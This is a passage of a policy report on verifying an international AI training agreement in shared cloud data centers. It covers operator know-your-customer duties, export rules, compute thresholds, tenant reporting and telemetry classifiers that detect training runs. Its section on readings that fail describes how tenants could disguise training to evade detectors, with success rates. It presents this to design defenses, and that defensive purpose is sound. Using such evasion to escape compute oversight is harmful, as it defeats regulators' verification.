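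The US rule proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and the identification requirement from a separate 2021 order. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who used computing on the scale of the largest AI projects. An international agreement would also need to cover these domestic customers, because checks on foreign customers alone would not reassure other governments.

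California's SB 1047 instead tied operators' duties to how much computing a customer used. It defined a computing cluster with the same figure of 10^20 operations per second. The bill would have required a cluster's operator to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. In the example facility, this would have applied to the large tenant and almost nobody else. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost. The state's 2025 law on large AI models has no similar duties for operators.

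The January 2026 US export rule makes customer checks by the operator a condition of exporting certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the seller must show that the company receiving the chips will carry out rigorous know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out unauthorized remote users, such as military ones. The seller must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The operator doesn't apply for the license, but it must supply this information to receive the chips.

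If the recipient rents out the chips, one condition requires the seller to verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless the agency agrees. An operator can write this into a contract, but most can't know whether customers comply. An operator that rents out whole machines usually can't tell whether a large file leaving the building contains model weights. There may also be little experience with the rule so far, since Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centers was close to zero, according to an August company statement cited by The Standard.

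The November rule requires a license when a data center anywhere outside the United States gives access to more computing power than about 750 H100 chips provide to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to investigate customers' direct and indirect ownership. The rule can apply to chips already in place if the operator later starts serving such customers, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

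If the large tenant in the example had a Chinese parent, its 40,000 H100-equivalents would be more than 50 times the threshold. As the agency interprets it, an older rule covers a Chinese company that is the main remote user of a data center, with over 50 percent of its computing. The tenant has only 40 percent, so that rule would not cover it. A test based on a tenant's share allows more computing in a larger data center, so it is a poor choice for an agreement about the size of training runs.

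The rule reaches beyond the operator's direct customers to anyone who gets access through an intermediary. According to WilmerHale, it also covers a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted one. An operator can ask its reseller who the end user is, but it has no contract with that user and may be unable to verify the answer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that if a data center can't or won't provide enough information, the chip seller must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale's reading is stricter: the seller is then presumed to know of a violation. Under either reading, an operator that doesn't ask who its end users are may stop receiving chips.

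The rule's one notable exception is that no license is needed if the data center provides computing only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. To rely on this exception, the operator has to know what the tenant is running, and it can't learn that from identity checks of the tenant's passport and bank details.

### Keeping records and reporting large customers

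Record keeping is probably the easiest duty to meet. Heim and colleagues rate it highly feasible because operators already keep records to send bills, fix faults and detect fraud. Records of which machines a customer rented, and for how long, are especially useful because the customer would find them very difficult or impossible to alter. By design, operators don't normally keep or inspect a customer's code and data, and an agreement should not require them to.

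Operators have no common format or retention period for their records, and each now sets its own policy. SB 1047 would have required them to keep records of their customer checks for seven years, and US export law generally requires five. An agreement needs a similar period because evidence of a forbidden run may appear only when somebody uses the model, long after the tenant has closed its account.

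The operator could keep most of this information and report only a summary of its largest customers. The simplest trigger for reporting is the maximum amount of computation a tenant could perform, which the operator can calculate from the rental contract before the tenant starts work. At top speed, the example tenant's machines could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 3 × 10^26 over the full 90 days. No real run would reach that speed, but the operator can calculate this upper limit without looking at the tenant's software. An average bystander tenant with 20 H100-equivalents could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^23 operations in the same 90 days. That is far below a reporting threshold of 10^26, so the operator would not need to disclose the tenant's name.

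This trigger would also apply to customers who only run finished models. The operator should therefore report that the tenant could have carried out a covered run, and let the tenant explain what it did. The operator could compare that explanation with its hardware readings, using methods described in a later section. A reseller would need the same duty toward its own customers. Operators would also have to share some records to detect a tenant that rents from several of them.

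An agreement should require operators to report suspected misuse. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That may help an operator that wants to report but worries about the legal consequences. It does little when the suspicious customer pays for 40 percent of the building, because the operator then has a financial reason not to report.

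### Suspending service on a lawful order

Operators already suspend accounts routinely. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to promptly shut down all the resources a customer was using to train or run models. An agreement would have to add a procedure specifying which authority can order a suspension, how the operator confirms that the order is genuine, and which accounts and machines it covers. The operator also needs instructions to preserve the tenant's files, because ordinary account closure may erase evidence.

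Heim and colleagues suggest milder measures than a full shutdown. An operator could withhold machines until a developer proves it has notified the government, or reduce a customer's capacity during an investigation. Withholding machines at the start seems better, since it doesn't interrupt anything. A shutdown mid-rental may also stop the tenant's other services, some of which might be important to people not involved in the training run.

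Heim and colleagues want to keep the roles of verifier and enforcer separate. A government may order a shutdown based on evidence the operator never sees, such as intelligence reports, and it may punish a violation the operator finds with a fine rather than a shutdown. Under an international agreement, the operator should therefore report facts and carry out orders, while a public authority decides whether a run broke the rules.

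How well that works depends on the threshold. The example tenant would need nearly its whole rental period to reach 10^26 operations, so an authority would have time to hear both sides before issuing an order. The tenant would pass the MIRI draft's limit within a day, so an agreement with that limit would need either officials on call around the clock or a rule letting operators suspend a tenant for a day or two on their own judgment.

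Under the November export rule, by contrast, a data center that already provided significant computing to the listed companies must get a license by about February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. This threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy more American chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

### Objections

Cost is the most practical objection, and official estimates do little to settle it. For the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 100 more license applications a year and estimated that each would take just under half an hour to submit. That estimate covers the form but little of the work of investigating remote users in another country. Heim and colleagues reply that very few customers rent enough computing to need a thorough check, and that far fewer companies can host them than there are banks. At an assumed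 price of two dollars per chip-hour, the example tenant's rental would cost about $173 million, so even an expensive background investigation would add little to the bill. The reply is much weaker for an agreement with low thresholds, because a small operator may have hundreds of customers to investigate if a tenant with 20 chips can carry out a reportable run.

A more serious concern is that these duties make private companies do the work of police. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has already said it will not sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia announced this while warning customers about the Remote Access Security Act, which was still a bill. A customer who loses service because of a supplier's policy may have no hearing or appeal. An operator that faces penalties for missing a hidden owner might also find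 it easier to refuse everyone from certain countries.

Defenders can point out that banks, airlines and telephone companies have similar duties. Heim and colleagues would limit the checks to large corporate customers, and they also acknowledge the risk of government overreach. Limiting operators to reporting facts and following lawful orders would answer much of the objection, but somebody at the operator would still have to decide whether a customer's ownership papers are convincing. Tenants should be able to challenge that decision before a public authority, and a later section considers how to protect operators that make it in good faith.

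Critics can also argue that the checks will mostly inconvenience honest customers, because a determined evader can set up shell companies, use false documents, disguise its work or split it among several accounts. Banks have struggled for decades with customers who split transactions to avoid reporting rules. The best reply is that computing is harder than money to hide from the company that supplies it. A tenant may lie about its name and purpose, but it can't use 40,000 chips without the operator knowing they are busy. The operator may still struggle to link accounts that look unrelated. If the operator itself is helping the evader, its six duties will be of little use, and the treaty body would need its own inspections and the chip makers' sales records to detect this.

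Strict rules may send business to countries with looser ones. Something like this happened after the United States restricted chip sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of advanced American chips as data centers there rented computing to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that supervision could make American cloud companies less attractive to foreign governments.

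An international agreement would partly solve this problem, since operators in all member states would have the same duties and none could attract customers by dropping them. The November rule offers one way to reach states outside the agreement. Its duties apply in any foreign data center that uses American chips, whoever owns it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. But this works only where operators depend on chips subject to US law. If a state that could make enough advanced chips itself stayed outside the agreement, its data centers could take the customers that operators elsewhere had to turn away.

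## What only the tenant can report

An operator that fulfills all its duties will still know little about what its largest tenant is training. Identity checks establish who the customer is, and billing records show the machines and hours used. Normally only the tenant knows the purpose of the run, the starting model, the planned FLOP, the contents of the code and training data, which safety tests it has done, and how much computing it has done elsewhere.

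Whether a training run is legal can depend on facts that only the tenant can report. Under the MIRI draft, a tenant that trains a new model may use 5 × 10^23 FLOP if inspectors approve. If the tenant starts from a model that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23 FLOP, so the same run would be illegal. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so the operator's records wouldn't show the difference.

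The starting model matters in the EU too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that builds on existing weights should count the computing that went into them. Suppose a tenant downloads a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and spends another 3 × 10^24 on it. The operator can account for only the 3 × 10^24, but the tenant's total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

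The MIRI draft doesn't say clearly whether the compute from successive training runs on one model is added together. If it isn't, a tenant could train a model in ten steps of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each and never file a report. An agreement should count the cumulative total, as the EU and California do, and only the tenant can report how much compute the earlier runs used.

### The report before a run

Article IV(2) of the MIRI draft requires a state to report any run above 10^22 FLOP to the treaty body before the run starts. In a rented facility, the state would have to get most of the information for that report from the tenant.

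| What Article IV(2) calls for | Who could supply it in a rented facility |
|---|---|
| All the training code | The tenant, or the company behind a managed training service if the tenant uses one |
| All the training data, with supervised access for the treaty body's staff | The tenant; the operator may store the files but doesn't normally open them |
| An estimate of the total FLOP | The tenant, from its plan; the operator can calculate only an upper limit |
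| Other documents the treaty body asks for | Mostly the tenant; the operator for the hardware and network |
| Changes to the training procedure during the run | The tenant |
| Saved copies of the model, during training and at the end | The tenant; the operator may hold the files without being able to identify or read them |
| Access to the building for the inspectors who approve the run | The operator |

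The draft's list is open-ended, but it doesn't name the run's purpose, the starting model, safety tests or computing done elsewhere. The treaty body could request these as additional documents, and the code would often show which model it loads, but putting them on the standard form would be simpler. The purpose could determine whether a run qualifies for an exemption the treaty body may grant, such as one for self-driving vehicles. A tenant has a reason to describe its work as exempt, but inspectors could compare the description with the code and data.

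Inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques on the treaty body's approved list. They would probably need one of the tenant's engineers to explain the code, since the operator's staff have never worked with it. A later section considers how to protect the code and data while inspectors examine them.

The FLOP estimate is the easiest item to check against the operator's records. One of the two methods the European Commission suggests is to multiply the number of chips, the time, the top speed of one chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieves. This is the earlier formula for the smallest facility, rearranged. The operator knows the first three numbers from the rental contract but may need the tenant to report the fourth. For the example tenant, at a third of top speed, the total is about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

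The second method works for many large language models and needs facts that only the tenant has:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the total FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights and similar adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware estimate. If the tenant instead reported 500 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the tenant would have to explain what the chips were doing for more than 90 percent of the time.

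A tenant may have an innocent reason for reporting less computing than the operator's bill indicates. The Commission lets developers leave out tests of a finished model, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one. The operator bills for all of this if the tenant does it in the same building, so there will usually be a gap. An agreement should make the tenant list the uses it left out, or inspectors won't be able to tell an ordinary gap from a hidden training run.

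The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. That margin is reasonable for a notification but would be loose for a ban, because a tenant could report 8 × 10^23 FLOP in good faith and then use 1.04 × 10^24, just over the MIRI draft's limit. Tenants that plan to come within 30 percent of a limit could send updated totals during the run.

Waiting for approval is expensive for a tenant that already has its machines. At two dollars per chip-hour, 40,000 idle chips cost about $1.9 million a day. The MIRI draft has inspectors give written approval at the training facility, so the tenant must at least know where it will train before it can get approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister draft from If Anyone Builds It, doesn't require approval on site. Under that version, an application counts as approved if the treaty body doesn't respond within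 30 days, although the body can extend the period, so a tenant could apply before it rented anything. Under the MIRI draft, the tenant and operator would probably sign a contract that starts only when the inspectors approve, and one of them would have to pay for the wait.

### Developer duties in existing laws

The EU, California and New York already have laws that place duties on AI developers, whether they own their chips or rent them.

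The EU's AI Act applies to a model's "provider", usually the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's cumulative training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers book their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. They should notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise keep track of the total for as long as they develop the model.

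The notification is much shorter than the MIRI draft's report. It mainly has to state the amount of computing, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. The European Commission can ask for more, and its *General FAQ* lists the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption among the things a provider must document.

A provider that rents its chips can't meet all of its duties alone. It needs the operator's electricity readings. If its model has systemic risk, it must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure, but it can't post its own guards in the operator's building. The provider would have to cover both the readings and the security in the rental contract. If the operator broke that contract, the provider would still answer to the Commission.

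Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but they have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission can fine providers from August 2, 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Act is a poor template for a training agreement in one respect, because its duties depend on where a company offers its model. It covers a developer that trains in Texas and sells in Paris, but may not cover one that trains in Frankfurt and never makes the model available in the EU. Some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market. But a provider from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, and a host state could require the same of foreign tenants. In the earlier example, this would give state A someone to contact when the company that designed the run was in state C.

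California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report on a new model no later than its release, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and summarize their risk assessments.

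Developers don't have to file any of these reports before training. A developer that uses its model only internally may never have to publish a release report, although the largest developers must send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. One draft of the vetoed SB 1047, as summarized by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. SB 53 is "much narrower" than the earlier bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

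SB 53's definition of a developer is still useful for an agreement because it depends on who starts the training and what they intend, not on whether they sell the result. The revenue test is less useful because a new company or a state laboratory could rent 40,000 chips without having any revenue. National Law Review notes that California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, so they may change. The department has to consider whether developers can know before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. An operator's records would help outsiders verify this.

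New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state has since amended the act.

All three laws are aimed at developers. A cloud company comes under them if it develops a large enough model of its own, as several do, but not just because it rents out machines. Similarly, in an example the Commission gives, a developer who uploads a model to another company's online repository remains the provider. So these laws offer a good deal of guidance on what a tenant should report, but they don't require a report from the operator that regulators could compare with the tenant's.

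### How many tenants the threshold covers

An agreement that uses the EU's or California's threshold would involve only the largest tenants in a shared facility, while the MIRI draft could involve nearly all of them. The table shows how many chips a tenant would need to reach each threshold in 90 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at a third of top speed. The last column shows the maximum number of tenants in the example facility that could reach each threshold if the large tenant keeps its 40,000 H100-equivalents and the others divide the remaining 60,000.

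| Threshold in FLOP | Rule | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Most tenants that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: report and approval | 4 | All of them |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft: ban on further training of older models | 39 | About 1,540 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: ban on training | 390 | About 150 |
| 10^25 | EU: notification | 3,900 | 16 |
| 10^26 | California: developer duties | 39,000 | 2 |

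Faster training would raise these numbers. Chips that use 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed work three times as fast, so a tenant would need about 13,000 of them to reach 10^26 FLOP, and five tenants in the building could do it. On those assumptions, sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which matches the estimate by Scher and colleagues. Renting them would cost about $5,600, and the run would still need the inspectors' approval. If a third of the 3,000 smaller tenants each trained one such model every 90 days, the inspectors would have to approve about 11 a day in this one facility.

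Worldwide counts show a similar pattern at higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. At 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's guide to what counts as a general-purpose model, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Both counts are probably well out of date, and neither includes models that their developers kept secret.

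Scher and colleagues set the reporting threshold so low because better training methods could make models of that size, which seem harmless today, more capable, and monitoring would give the treaty body some warning. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10^24. A treaty that lowered its threshold to keep up would go from covering at most two tenants in the example facility to covering about 125. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better methods, but in an emergency the head of the treaty body may still lower the threshold immediately, for up to 30 days without the council's approval. A tenant in the middle of a run could then suddenly have to file a report.

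A better arrangement would have two levels. Tenants above a low threshold could file a short statement of the purpose, the starting model and the expected FLOP, which would take perhaps an hour. The treaty body would ask for code and data only above a higher threshold, or when the statement didn't match the operator's records. This would catch less than the MIRI draft, since nobody would look at the code of most small runs, but it seems more likely to work in a building with thousands of tenants.

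### Who counts as the tenant

A tenant rents computing capacity and decides what runs on it. Sometimes one company rents the capacity and another decides what to run, so the treaty has to specify which of them signs the report.

A reseller's customer is the simplest case. The reseller has the contract with the operator, but the customer is the tenant because it rents the machines from the reseller, decides what to do with them, writes the code and starts the run. Under the original plan for Abilene, the tenant would have been OpenAI, not Microsoft. The reseller could truthfully sign only a statement of which customer had which machines and when. The operator still needs this statement to know whether an account with 40,000 chips serves one developer or fifty. If there are several resellers in a row, each would have to identify the next, and the last would have to identify the company that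 ran the job.

The definition can exclude both companies when a subsidiary rents machines for its parent. The subsidiary signs the rental contract and the parent's engineers design the run, so neither company meets both parts. Only the parent can truthfully report on the code, data and purpose. A treaty could therefore define the tenant as whoever decides what runs, whether it rents the machines directly or through another company. The subsidiary should also sign the part of the report about the rental, especially if it is the only company in the group that the host state can easily reach.

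SB 53's definition of an "affiliate" would help here because it covers any person that controls another, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. However, the law combines affiliates only to calculate revenue and doesn't expressly combine their computing. If two sister companies each did half of a project, an agreement with the same wording might treat them as separate small developers. The agreement should require the parent to report the whole group's computing on any one model.

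Two firms developing a model together can pass the threshold without either hiding anything. Suppose each rents 20,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days under its own account. At a third of top speed, each firm's chips perform about 5.1 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold, but the joint run passes it. The treaty therefore has to apply the threshold to the whole run, and the operator should ask whether accounts that share a fast network connection are working on the same job.

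When two firms train a model together, there may also be no one who can sign for everything, since one firm might supply the code and the other confidential data that it won't show its partner. The European Commission says that when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. That guidance is too uncertain for a report due before training, because inspectors would need to know whom to question. The firms should have to name a lead company with the authority to stop the run. It would sign the overall report, and each partner would sign for the parts that only it can see.

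Fine-tuning through a managed service is the hardest case. The customer decides whether to train the model, uploads the examples and chooses a few settings. The service company supplies the training code and the starting model, and often keeps the resulting weights. The customer could not truthfully sign a statement about code it has never seen. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model in such a case. On that test, the service company would usually file the report, with a signed statement from the customer about the data and purpose.

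Few of these jobs would need a report. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, and reaching even the MIRI draft's reporting threshold would take about 24 billion tokens. The draft's limit for older models would be harder to apply to a service with thousands of customers, because the service might improve a single model a little with each customer's data. No customer would know the running total, so the company that keeps the weights would have to track it.

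## Tracing a large job to the tenant that runs it

A tenant's report is useful only if someone can check it against what happened on the machines. That requires workload attribution, which means establishing which tenant ran a job, what kind of job it was and how much computing it used. The operator starts by linking each account to a company and then to specific chips and hours. From these it can calculate the most computing the tenant could have done. It then infers the type of job from outside signs, compares the result with the tenant's report and looks into any mismatch. The early steps use ordinary business records and are fairly dependable. Inferring the type of job is harder, and the best evidence on it comes from three studies published since June 2026, none of which tested a working data center with many tenants.

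### From the account to the chips

An identity check gives the operator a company name for each account, but one company may open several accounts under different names. Operators already collect data that can expose some of these. Heim and colleagues list bank accounts, time zones, device types and web cookies. Two accounts that share several of these may belong to one tenant, though a careful tenant can vary them all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor might be coordinating all of a cloud provider's customers. That assumption is sensible for designing a treaty, but an operator needs some evidence that a hospital and a card-payment company work together before treating them as one suspect.

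Network traffic can provide evidence that separate accounts are running the same job. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange data constantly. According to Heim and colleagues, traffic between chips indicates that they are working on the same job, even if the operator can't tell what the job is. If machines in two supposedly unrelated accounts exchange data all day, the operator has a good reason to add the accounts' computing together.

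The link from the account to the hardware is the strongest part of the chain. Operators bill some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months, so they have to record which account had which machine and when. However, the list of machines changes during a long rental because hardware fails. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, the example tenant's 40,000 chips would have about 19 failures a day, and the operator might swap in a different machine after each failure. An agreement should therefore require operators to log the serial number of each machine and when the tenant started and stopped using it, since the rental contract alone would soon be out of date.

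### The ceiling on operations

Compute accounting is the estimation of how many operations a tenant used. It rearranges the earlier formula for the smallest facility that could host a covered run:

C = N × r × u × t

The example tenant has 40,000 chips (N), each with a top speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second (r), for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds (t). If the job achieves 34 percent of top speed (its utilization, u), it performs about 1.05 × 10^26 operations (C). At full utilization, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^26.

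This tenant passes 10^26 operations only if its utilization averages more than about 32.5 percent of top speed. Utilization is the one number missing from the rental contract. If the tenant reported 30 percent, it would be below the threshold, and the billing records alone couldn't prove the report wrong.

Regulators can also disagree about a chip's top speed. Heim and colleagues estimate in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100 chips to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization. With the figures used here, the number is about 38,000. The footnote doesn't give a top speed, but its other numbers imply about 630 trillion FLOP per second, a little under two-thirds of 990 trillion. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the chip or allowed for some other loss. At 630 trillion, the example tenant would perform only about 6.7 × 10^25 operations,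 well under the threshold. An agreement should specify the speed to use for each type of chip, so that two regulators don't reach opposite conclusions about the same rental.

That list would also need a speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the tenant's ceiling to about 6.2 × 10^26. Operators can't assume that training always uses the slower 16-bit arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a large language model that its developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic.

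The operator can reduce the uncertainty about utilization by measuring it. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they execute, and the operator may also be able to measure how much data moves through their memory and between machines. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters on the chip that would keep a count for this purpose. Hardware-backed readings would give an inspector more confidence that the figures came from those chips.

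Even an exact count of operations is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Heim and colleagues point out that the operator can't know whether every operation contributed to the run.

### Training or inference

The amount of computing a tenant uses doesn't show whether it was training a model or using one, so the operator needs workload classification, which infers the type of job from signs visible from outside it. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic to the Internet. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users continually, and its load varies with how many of them are awake. In six interviews, cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

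A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases into groups. In early research, classifiers trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from MIT's Supercloud system could tell ten model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy. Recognizing an architecture is useful, but it doesn't show whether a job is training a model or running one, because both can use the same architecture. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few hardware setups, so the results may not carry over to a commercial data center.

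The 2026 studies directly test whether training can be distinguished from inference. They differ mainly in how close their sensors are to the chip.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect whether a chip was training a model. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of the training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other jobs. The method is attractive for a shared facility because the readings don't include the tenant's code, training data or model weights.

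However, the runs were tiny compared with a covered run, using at most eight chips on one machine and lasting less than three minutes on average. Accuracy also depended on the hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one type of data center chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90 percent, but that could still mean misclassifying nearly one job in ten. An operator would do better to collect labeled examples on its own machines first, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

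Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current going into a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The step in training that updates the model's weights was especially easy to recognize. An inspector who distrusts the chip's own readings could measure its current this way, but fitting a probe to each of 40,000 chips would be a lot of work. Checking a random sample of the tenant's chips might be more practical.

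In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected training from the power use of a whole facility. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that can follow a drifting signal. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, and needed a meter that takes only two readings a second.

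That study used only simulated data, in which the main job accounted for 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. In the example facility, the large tenant has 40 percent of the chips, and several other tenants might be training smaller models at the same time. A meter on the building also can't show which tenant is doing the training. Meters on individual racks would help if each rack served only one tenant, because the operator could then use its log to link a rack's signal to an account.

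### Where the readings fail

Under some forms of rental, the operator can't rely on the chips' own readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a dishonest tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system or the hardware. That assumption fits virtual machines, but a tenant that rents whole machines often installs its own operating system, so the operator may be unable to read the chips' counters or may have no reason to trust them. It would then have to rely on power meters and network switches, which the tenant doesn't control. Very large tenants matter most to an agreement and are likely to want whole machines, so the most convenient readings may be missing for them.

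More detailed readings can slow a job too much to be taken all the time. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one proposed method relies on a tool for finding faults in chip programs and adds between 1,200 and 5,300 percent to a job's running time. A job that normally takes one day would take at least 13.

A tenant may also try to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on 20 families of disguise, each time leaving one family out of the examples it learned from. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when the test included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. On the hardest cases, accuracy was 43 to 87 percent.

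However, disguising a training job can take much more computing. Of the eight methods that Kimpson and colleagues tried, only one defeated their detector, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model to the same standard. If that held for the example tenant, it would need between 77,000 and 147,000 chips instead of 40,000 to finish in 90 days. That range runs from most of the chips in the building to more than the building holds, so hiding the type of job would make the size of the rental much more conspicuous. Nobody has shown that a large model would need this much extra computing, though, and some of the disguises in the other study may need less.

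The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may come to look more alike as developers improve models through fine-tuning and by letting them compute more when they answer a question. Reinforcement learning already combines the two. The model produces many answers, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model based on their scores. A classifier that has learned to recognize older kinds of training might label much of such a run as inference. The operator would have to keep collecting new examples for the classifier, and the agreement would have to specify whether the computing used to produce the answers counts toward the threshold.

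All of these readings are also less useful if the operator is dishonest. Heim and colleagues note that when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm or close partners, both benefit from false reports. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need chips whose readings the operator can't switch off or fake. A power meter that inspectors install and seal themselves avoids some of this problem, which is the main argument for the facility-level method despite its weaker evidence.

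### False alarms

An error rate that looks small in a study can produce many false accusations in a shared facility. Suppose the example facility has 5,000 tenants, and only the large one carries out a covered run. A classifier with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, applied to all of them, will flag about 250 innocent tenants. Even if it catches the right one, only one flag in 251 will be correct. At the 3.06 percent rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would still flag about 150 innocent tenants. Heim and colleagues think even a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice because of the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

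Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a power meter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per period would raise nearly three false alarms a day in a building where nobody was training. The operator should combine the results over a longer period before acting. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, this reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent for a full day of observation.

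The simplest remedy is for the operator to check size first and classify only the jobs of tenants whose ceiling reaches the threshold. The table shows the largest number of tenants in the example facility that could still need checking after a 90-day rental, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, 5,000 tenants and a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Threshold in FLOP | H100-equivalents needed at full speed | Most tenants left to check | False alarms among them |
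|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 47 | About 2 |
| 10^24 | 130 | 462 | About 23 |
| 10^23 | 13 | About 4,600 | About 230 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 | 5,000 | About 250 |

The operator's staff could investigate five tenants individually and might not need a classifier. At the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, the size check rules out hardly any tenants. An agreement with a threshold that low would need a far more accurate classifier than any in these studies, or would have to accept random checks of a small share of tenants.

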